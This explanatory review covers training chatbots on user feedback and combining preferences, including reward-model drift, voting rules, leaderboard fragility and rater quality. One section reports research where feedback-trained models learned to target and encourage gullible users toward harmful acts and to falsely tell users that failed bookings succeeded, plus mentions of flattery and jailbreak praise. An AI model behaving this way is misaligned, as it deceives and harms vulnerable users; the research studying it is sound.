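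Version 12 also used far more emojis, but that can't be the whole explanation, because emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%. Such habits also don't always come from the reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, and the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

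### Why last month's reward model failed on new labels

Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model as annotators supplied new batches of labels. The table shows how often each model's judgments of answers in existing conversations matched the annotators' judgments, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
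|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model scored 72.5% on its own batch and 57.2% on the next batch, less than four weeks later. When annotators judged answers in conversations they were having themselves, the score fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than chance.

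One possible cause is that the annotators changed their standards or that new people joined the team. Meta also released new versions of the characters between batches, so annotators were comparing different answers to different messages. Training can also remove the kinds of answer that the old reward model scores badly, leaving more new pairs in which it gives both answers similar scores. Part of the gap may not involve time, since labels from one batch probably share characters, topics and annotators.

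The last row of the table suggests that the conversations mattered more. The December model matched the labels in all four batches about equally well. If annotators had reversed their preferences about the same kind of material, a single model could hardly have matched both the old and new labels, unless it could infer the period from the conversation. The researchers also say they kept the guidelines consistent and adjusted them as little as possible. Having the current annotators rejudge the September pairs would help show whether preferences had changed.

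Recent conversations were valuable regardless of who judged them. Running reinforcement learning on users' messages to the latest version, rather than to earlier versions, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Users therefore contributed a great deal to CharacterFlywheel by supplying the conversations, even though paid annotators made most of the judgments.

### What users' replies contain

Many users who never rate answers still point out problems in their replies. For example, a user who gets a chart and writes "Could you label the y-axis?" has given feedback without meaning to.

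Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In longer conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback, whereas users gave hearts to 0.1% of Meta AI's answers. Most of the feedback in the messages was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something that was missing.

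Praise was rare, and many of the praised answers in the LMSYS log went to users who were trying to get around a model's safety training and encouraged it when they succeeded. A developer who trained on praise alone would reinforce those answers. Finding feedback automatically is also difficult. GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it picked out actually contained any.

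Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once with only the original request. On the LMSYS data, a reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases, or 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint. Training on the rewritten answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. The researchers concluded that one can learn a lot about users from their replies, but that the replies are a noisy training signal.

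Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault. They ran a similar comparison on 1,000 real complaints, but first checked whether each rewrite had dealt with the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash's rewrites did so 70% of the time when the model had not seen the complaint and 89% when it had. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

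The researchers then took the cases where only the rewrite that used the complaint had addressed it, and asked an AI judge which answer was better overall. The judge picked the corrected answer 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It seemed to favor improvements in style. Anyone relying on that judge would have concluded that the complaints were useless.

The results on real complaints depend on another AI model's decisions about whether a rewrite had dealt with the complaint, and those decisions agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). A rewriter that has read a complaint will address it more often than one that hasn't, which shows that the complaint contained something the rewriter wouldn't have predicted, but not that the user was right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also discarded about half of the complaints because they reflected one person's wishes, such as wanting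 a recipe to be vegan.

Their other experiment is easier to interpret. They planted errors in good answers, so the correct fix was known, and here the AI checker agreed well with people (kappa = 0.81). They also varied how much the feedback revealed.

| What the feedback revealed | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
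| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down corresponds to the second row. It produced about a third of the improvement that a full correction did, so a company that records only the click loses most of what an informed user could have told it. The feedback came from an AI model that knew exactly where each error was, so real users would be less reliable. The models that received the feedback only revised individual answers and were not trained on the results.

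Votes on public websites also suggest that AI judges can't stand in for users. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, analysed 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When they asked AI models to write more popular answers, the models added explicit reasoning, but the answers people had voted for stood out more for their emotion and style. A developer who relied on a model to learn what users enjoy would have been misled, though popularity doesn't make an answer more accurate.

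### Learning whom to please

A few months before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible effects of using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, while other AI models played the users and supplied the ratings.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice. A minority, described in their backgrounds as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to encouragement to go ahead. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the trained model encouraged this group and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

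The small size of the group offers little protection because the model can distinguish these users by their conversations. If it responded to everyone the same way, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and put off 98%. By adapting its responses, it can gain the extra approval of the 2% without losing the approval of the rest. The model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

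In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model began steering people away from booking at all. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the total.

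Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. The exception is a rater who chats with the model, as Anthropic's early crowd workers did. The same reasoning would apply to Meta's annotators when they talked to the characters.

Since all the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) extended this work to simulated audiences for sales, elections and social media. Training on their feedback generally made two small models more persuasive, and one model's win rate on social media posts rose by 7.5 percentage points. The study also examined increases in harmful behaviour.

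Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take personal decisions out of their hands. Users gave all three types a thumbs-up more often than average.

The ratings depended on whether people had noticed any harm. Ratings were more favourable than average when a transcript showed that someone had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when someone had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. Companies can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to click thumbs-down.

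Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer, so the type of conversation may explain part of the difference in ratings. Paid or curated data may not solve the problem, because the researchers also found that a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering ones.

### Faults in the users and faults in the click

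If every user honestly rated every answer, the problems above that come from who clicks and when would disappear, but those that come from what users know or want would remain. A company can use this distinction to decide what to fix.

Hearts on farewells belong to the first kind. The share of answers that get a heart is roughly the share that satisfy users, multiplied by the share of satisfied users who click. Suppose a thorough answer satisfies 90% of users and one in 1,000 satisfied users sends a heart, while a cheerful goodbye satisfies 60% and two in 1,000 send one. Per 100,000 answers of each type, the thorough answer gets 90 hearts and the goodbye gets 120. Asking a random sample of users for a rating at random moments would help, provided that most of them replied.

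Which conversations users choose to rate can also change over time. In the Claude ratings, the share of conversations that could disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. A company could then see a growing problem in its ratings even if its conversations as a whole had not changed.

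The yes-or-no format of user feedback seems to do less damage than letting users choose when to give it. Han and colleagues took preference comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs. Every remaining answer had a label, so the experiment tested the format without the effect of users choosing when to respond.

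*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used a simulation to separate the effect of misread reactions from that of uninformed users. A very small shopping agent practised each day and trained each night on the attempts that a second model had judged successful from the user's reaction. The simulated shoppers knew what the agent had bought. One version of the second model treated polite thanks after a failed attempt as approval. In three of five runs with that version, the agent's score fell from 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3 after a single night.

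A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 that the agent reached when it trained on the true outcomes. The shoppers' reactions had contained the information, and interpreting them better recovered it. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22.

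Kongsilp then tested a customer-service setting in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. The second model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting reactions more carefully can't fix this, because the customers don't know that the agent failed. The models were tiny and the people were simulated, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the distinction between misread reactions and uninformed customers applies there too.

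| Problem | Would honest ratings from every user fix it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts cluster on goodbyes | Yes | Ask for ratings at random moments |
| Some topics attract more positive clicks | Partly | Compare answers to the same prompt |
| Polite thanks look like approval | Yes | Learn only from clear verdicts |
| Users can't see that a task failed | No | Check the outcome directly |
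| Users like being agreed with | No | Ask again later, or use raters with relevant training |

Honest ratings also wouldn't correct for users' rising standards. Screening out inattentive users would remove some careless clicks, but an attentive user can still enjoy flattery or fail to notice that a booking failed.

It is unclear which kind of fault did more damage in the GPT-4o update. People who enjoyed the flattery may have clicked the rating button more often than those who disliked it. But OpenAI's A/B tests also track how much people use the product, which doesn't depend on anyone pressing a button, so many users may have liked the new version, at least for a few days. OpenAI could investigate by asking a random sample of users and a group of paid raters to choose between the same pairs of answers from before and after the update. If the random sample also chose flattery, a better rating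 button would not have prevented the problem, and if the paid raters did too, neither would replacing the users.

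## What pooled preferences represent when the sample is unbalanced

Even if every user rated every answer honestly, a developer would have to combine the ratings into a single score. Standard training counts each comparison equally, so a group that supplies more comparisons has more influence on the result.

Suppose 70% of daily chatbot users and 40% of everyone else prefer answer A to answer B. If daily users supply 80% of the votes, A gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%. But if they make up only 30% of the population the developer wants to serve, A's support in that population is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 49%, and B is the more popular answer.

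Individuals can be over-represented too. About 20 annotators supplied 80% of Anthropic's early data. If those 20 contributed equal amounts and the other 95 split the rest equally, the pool reflected individual tastes about as broadly as equal contributions from 31 people would have (31 is one divided by the sum of the squared shares).

### Reweighting the votes

The usual remedy is post-stratification, which reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a target population. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, X's weight is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and Y's is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. With 1,000 votes, the 800 from X count as 300 and the 200 from Y count as 700, which lowers A's support to 49%.

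The price is precision, because most of the result now depends on 200 people. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted votes that would carry the same information:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5, so the developer can no longer tell whether A or B is ahead. This estimate is still more useful than a precise one for the wrong population. Recruiting 300 people from X and 700 from Y would have avoided the loss of precision.

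Post-stratification assumes that the members of Y who take part resemble those who don't. Suppose only a quarter of Y ever rates answers, and 40% of that quarter prefer A, compared with 60% of the rest. Y's true support for A is then 55%, and the population's is 59.5%. Reweighting still gives 49%, which wrongly suggests that only a minority prefer A and is further from the true figure than the raw 64%.

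Quotas rely on the same assumption. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a method that selects panels of raters to match a population's demographics, much as a citizens' assembly does, and trains on their preferences. The panels come from PRISM's paid participants, so quotas can correct each group's share but can't add people who would never have signed up.

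### How one score combines different preferences

Even with the right mix of people, combining their preferences into a single score still requires a way to settle disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people want different things, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

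Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small term that stops the scores from growing without limit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives the exact equation. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the answers end up ranked by their average win rates.

This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, the win rates are as follows.

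| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A usually beats both B and C, but B has the highest average win rate and so the highest score. If A's score is 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. Under these scores, B should beat A 58% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time.

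If nobody ever sees C, the only comparison left is A against B, and A wins it even though nobody's opinion has changed. If C appears only sometimes, equally often against A and B, then B stays ahead until comparisons of A with B make up half of the total. So the pooled ranking can depend as much on which answers people compare as on who compares them.

A developer might reasonably prefer B as a compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% of people rank A last. But B's lead depends on C, an answer that nobody ranks first.

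C also sits directly below B in everyone's ranking, so it could be a slightly worse version of B, perhaps with a clumsy sentence added. Adding such a copy is enough to make B win. This is a real problem for leaderboards that use average win rates. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, cite earlier research showing that a company can raise its model's rank by entering many other models that are almost as good. People would probably also agree on which of two near-copies is worse. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Arena's votes between near-copies look more decisive than votes between less similar models, although a theory of limited attention predicts the opposite.

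Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In their test, AI models judged answers to a single prompt, and adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores much more than the reweighted ones. The method works only if the developer has a good measure of similarity.

Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the 60% who prefer A pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins with 60%. A single user judging one pair of answers has little opportunity to do this, but an organised group could try.

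The proof assumes unlimited votes, equal exposure for every pair and a separate score for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a close match with Borda counts in a small simulation that met these conditions. A chatbot's training data rarely meets them, because most prompts come with only a few answers and the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write endless answers and changes while developers collect votes.

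The result fits leaderboards better, because they do have a list of candidates. HUMAINE uses a Borda count by design. Petrova and colleagues score each chatbot by its expected points in a tournament against the 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. This score equals its average win rate multiplied by 27. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so researchers who analyse its votes may first give the common pairs less weight, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) treats both the choice of pairs and the formula that combines the votes as parts of the ranking method.

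### What votes leave out

A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of customers, who find it a minor nuisance, and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Reweighting would help if low-income students were under-represented among the customers, but the other customers would still outvote them as long as those students were a minority.

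No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose half of the population scores A 10 points above B, and the other half scores B 1 point above A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A gets 63% of the votes. If the first half's gap were 20 points, A's average lead would more than double, from 4.5 to 9.5 points, but A would still get 63% because the first half was already choosing A almost every time. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, even with two people, two answers and unlimited data.

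The order of the scores is often right even when their sizes are wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank answers in the order of their average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. Advice about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because people disagree about it much more strongly than about most advice.

### Modelling the groups

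A developer who knows each voter's group can model the groups directly, as HUMAINE does when it adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics. Hierarchical models like this use partial pooling, which pulls a group's estimate towards the overall result when the group has few votes.

For example, suppose overall support for A is 50%, and each group's estimate is pulled toward that figure by adding 40 votes, split evenly. A group that gives A 14 of its 20 votes gets an estimate of (14 + 20) / 60 = 57%, while one that gives A 1,400 of 2,000 votes gets nearly 70%. Petrova and colleagues then weight the groups using American and British census figures.

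Partial pooling reduces the noise that large weights would otherwise magnify, but it also makes a small group with unusual views look more ordinary than it is. The model adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference found only among, say, older Asian conservatives.

Another option is to train a separate model for each group, as Ali and colleagues did with their chatbots. Each group then needs enough data, and the developer must decide which model should answer a user whose group is unknown. Each model also averages over the disagreement within its group, which was considerable in Ali and colleagues' data.

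### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, needs no information about the voters. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a large σ.

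A cautious developer can then judge answers by the low end of their range of scores. Suppose answer A has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while answer B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. B is better on average, but at the 1st percentile A scores 0.53 and B scores −3.2, so the developer chooses A.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which raters judged some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained the combined reward models without labels showing which standard the raters had used. Then, using prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The distributional results below come from a version that assigns probabilities to fixed score levels, which did better than the version that uses a bell curve.

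| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from penalising answers whose scores varied widely, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score. The drawback is that this penalises any answer that divides people, including a frank answer to a question about religion. The model also can't distinguish between variation caused by different groups, different instructions or careless clicks.

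In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) try to make the reward reflect how many people would prefer an answer. Having several people judge every pair would be ideal but expensive, so they asked a Llama model for ten simulated judgments instead. They then trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the simulated judgments agreed.

In a test of the method, three annotators looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many people out of ten would choose each one. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with more than one good answer, and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with a single right answer. The gain is small, and the estimates are three people's guesses about what everyone else would choose. The method also widens the gap between the scores in the original human rater's favour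 whichever side the simulated judges take, even if nine of the ten disagree with that rater.

### Lotteries instead of rankings

Pooled preferences sometimes have no overall winner. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, which hides that each one loses to another by two to one.

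A maximal lottery, which the mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s, gives each option a probability. The probabilities are set so that an option drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. In the three-way cycle, each answer gets one-third. In the earlier 60–40 example, A gets 100% whether or not C is available, because it beats both rivals. Adding copies of an option does not help it.

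Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, calculated maximal lotteries from Arena and HUMAINE votes. The Arena data were 37,109 votes on 23 models from April to July 2025. On these data, the ordinary maximal lottery always selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest model overall but did noticeably worse with some groups of voters.

The researchers therefore also calculated robust lotteries, which protect the worst-off group. They let a fraction ρ of the population's weight move between groups and chose the lottery that does best under the worst such shift. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary lottery, and at ρ = 1 the worst-off group alone determines the outcome. On Arena, the lottery at ρ = 1 spread the probability across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

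The researchers tested robust lotteries on held-out votes from Arena, where they grouped voters by language, and HUMAINE, where they grouped them by ethnicity. In both datasets, the lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-off groups and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. On Arena, the gap in overall win rate between the original and held-out votes also fell from about 6 percentage points to 2, so the robust lottery depended less on quirks of the data.

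Arena votes come without demographics, so Khalaf and colleagues grouped them by the language of the prompt (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). This grouping is crude, since Polish users may prefer a model for writing better Polish and not because their values differ from other users' values.

Their examples of disagreement between languages also rely on few votes. English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash while the other three groups preferred Gemini, but only 5 votes were in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. If two models were equally good, the three smaller groups would all disagree with the English speakers about one time in eight by chance. Some such splits are inevitable among 253 possible pairs of models.

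Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for how large ρ should be to allow for sampling error. For four groups and 37,109 votes, the formula gives about 0.025 at 95% confidence, so sampling error alone justifies moving only about 2.5% of the weight. A developer who chooses a much larger ρ must either doubt that the voters represent the population or think that the worst-off group deserves priority.

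*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate lottery for each context, such as a type of prompt or group of users. Each context has votes on only a few pairs of models, so the method estimates the missing comparisons statistically and corrects for errors in those estimates. It assumes that, within a context, whether a vote exists is unrelated to what the vote would have been. That is plausible when a website chooses the pairs at random, but not when users click only if an answer delights or annoys them.

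The next table shows what each method needs and whether ordinary users' feedback could supply it.

| Method | Data needed besides the votes | Available from users' feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Each voter's group and its share of the target population | Rarely |
| Hierarchical model | Each voter's group | Rarely |
| Separate model for each group | Each voter's group, and many votes from each | Rarely |
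| Distributional reward model | Nothing about the voter | Yes |
| Reward based on the share who agree | Several people's judgments of the same pair | Rarely, since users see different answers |
| Maximal lottery | Votes covering most pairs of models | Yes, on side-by-side voting sites |
| Robust lottery | As above, plus each voter's group | Partly, using language |

Paid raters can fill in a demographic survey. A chatbot company could ask its users to do the same, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused. It could also guess users' demographics from their names or conversations, but some guesses would be wrong and many users would object. Methods that protect particular groups are therefore easiest to use with paid raters, even when the developer wants to serve lay users.

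### How much depends on a few votes and models

Public rankings can look more certain than they are. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the top model. Removing two votes was enough to move one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, above another version. In those two votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Surprising results like these affect scores more than expected results do in the Bradley-Terry model. Each vote pulls a model's score up or down by the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the model's predicted chance of winning. A loss in an even match pulls the score down by 0.5 units, while a loss when the model had a 95% chance of winning pulls it down by 0.95. A misclick in favor of such a weak opponent therefore lowers the stronger model's score nearly twice as much as a misclick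 in an even match.

This was a worst-case search, so removing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. The result mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied, so a user would lose little by choosing the wrong one. The same is true of basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

The MT-bench benchmark was much sturdier, and changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this. The questions seem to matter more than the experts, because MT-bench was also fairly sturdy when an AI model was the judge (1.7%). It also compared only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the gaps between scores are wide.

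The choice of which models to show can also distort a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million Arena battles from January 2024 to April 2025. On some days, Arena showed models from OpenAI or Google ten times as often as it ever showed models from smaller developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. It had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

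Retiring a model can distort a ranking when users' questions change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, then shifted the battles from one kind to the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the order of the whole ranking, because its old results no longer reflected what people were asking. In another simulation with seven models, limiting which models could be compared with each other put the bottom four in the wrong order. The researchers chose these scenarios to expose the problem, so the simulations show that it can happen but not how badly it affected Arena.

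They also found that Arena let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Many of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Their proposals, such as publishing every score and retiring open and closed models at equal rates, would make the ranking easier to trust regardless of who benefited.

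### Whose preferences should count

All these corrections require the developer to choose a target population, and voting data can't determine that choice. In the first example, 64% is the right figure if the developer wants to satisfy the people who currently give feedback, and 49% if it wants to reflect the wider population.

Researchers weight their samples to different populations. Petrova and colleagues weight HUMAINE's results to the census. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights its survey to AI users, who are younger and better educated than adults in general, and argues that census weights would tilt the results towards the profile of people who don't use AI. Both choices are reasonable, but census weights describe adults in general, while the survey's weights describe AI users.

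Users know what they need and have to live with the answers, which is the case for relying on their preferences. However, a chatbot's earlier training partly determines who its current users are. If it serves older people badly, many will leave and stop giving feedback, and the next version will reflect their preferences even less, especially if developers weight the data to match current users.

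Citizens have a claim to be included because chatbots can affect schools, jobs and elections even for people who never use one. A representative panel would also make a company's decisions easier to defend in public. But people who have never used a chatbot may struggle to judge which answer would help a user, and a national panel leaves out users in other countries.

Some people have a stake in one particular answer. A landlord who asks for a letter threatening eviction may be delighted with the result, but the tenant who receives it cannot rate it. The tenant has more at stake than most citizens, and neither user feedback nor census weights would reflect that. A developer would struggle to recruit such people as raters, because almost every request affects someone different.

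On some questions, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together, knowledge should count for more than popularity, because the right answer doesn't depend on how many people like it. Somebody still has to choose the experts, though, and pharmacists have no special authority over how bluntly a chatbot should speak to someone who is dying.

Ali and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the central challenge is to find a fair process for deciding whose values matter. Choosing a voting rule still involves that decision, since every rule in this section favours someone. Padmakumar and colleagues weight everyone equally, an approach they call utilitarian, and accept that this leaves open how to represent minorities fairly. They also question whether one model should represent everybody.

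As with the parking appeal, it would help to split the judgment into parts instead of using one score for every purpose. A user's taste in tone or length affects hardly anyone else, so the chatbot can follow it without averaging it with other people's. A panel that includes the people affected can set limits on harm to others. Some requests are harder to split. A question about abortion can be medical, personal and political at once, and people who disagree about abortion will also disagree about which parts of the question are medical, personal or political.

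## Correcting for careless and inconsistent raters

Standard training gives a careless choice the same weight as a careful one. If all raters made mistakes equally often, the mistakes would weaken the signal without favouring any group. But when one group makes more mistakes than another, it loses influence.

Suppose that 80% of one group of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and 80% of a second group of 100 prefer B, so an accurate count would be a tie. People in the first group record the wrong choice 10% of the time, and people in the second 30% of the time. A then gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the first group's votes and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% of the second's. A wins with 56% overall because the first group makes fewer errors. Collecting more votes at the same error rates would make the developer more confident in the 56% without moving it closer to 50%.

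An error rate of *e* pulls a group's vote towards 50%, leaving 1 − 2*e* of its true distance from an even split. A group with a 10% error rate keeps 80% of its influence, and a group with a 30% error rate keeps 40%. The second group may make more errors for reasons other than laziness, such as reading in a second language.

Removing the careless raters can make the imbalance worse. If all the errors come from people who click at random, and are therefore wrong half the time, the first group must contain 20 such people and the second 60. Removing them leaves 80 careful people in the first group, 64 of whom prefer A, and 40 in the second, 8 of whom prefer A. A's share rises from 56% to 60% (72 out of 120). To restore the tie, the developer also has to reweight the two groups so that they count equally.

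### Checks on paid raters

Employers mainly use four checks, and each removes a different kind of bad data.

| Check | What it removes | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before hiring | People with a poor record or without the necessary skills | Misses people who stop trying later |
| Attention checks and test questions | People who aren't reading | Misses brief lapses, and a chatbot can pass |
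| Repeated items | People who click at random | Penalises honest people who face close calls |
| Agreement with colleagues | People whose answers bear no relation to anyone else's | Penalises people with unusual views |

The choice of test questions affects which raters are screened out. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited Prolific workers with approval ratings of at least 95% and tested them on four passages that earlier annotators had labelled almost unanimously. In one passage, a speaker describes encouraging their sons and daughter to have the grandchildren vaccinated, and the right label is "Family & Friends". Someone who gets this wrong probably hasn't read the passage. Passages that had divided the earlier annotators would have screened out people who read carefully but disagreed with the label.

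Strict checks are expensive because employers usually have to pay the people they reject. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether readers can tell if "they" refers to one person or several, researchers discarded the work of 23 out of 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost of crowd work from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100, so they were cheaper once the discarded work was counted.

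### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

These checks mostly assume that a rater who cheats will give bad answers. A rater who pastes the task into a chatbot may give very good ones, but the developer then gets the chatbot's preferences instead of a person's.

Crowd workers were using chatbots for their tasks soon after ChatGPT was released. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated that about a third of 161 Prolific workers asked to summarise scientific abstracts in 2023 had used one. In a second experiment, the researchers directly asked some workers not to use a chatbot and showed them the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" had almost no effect. The chatbot-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones but were more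 similar to each other.

Later figures vary with the task and the method. According to Stanford GSB, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific participants said they had used chatbots for some of their survey work. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a lower figure from more direct evidence, the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants recorded between May and July 2025. The researchers looked for people who had pasted their text or typed too little to have written it. About 9% had submitted answers that probably came from a chatbot or another person, despite measures to deter this. These participants did better than the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a test of quality would have favoured them, but they were less consistent across related questions.

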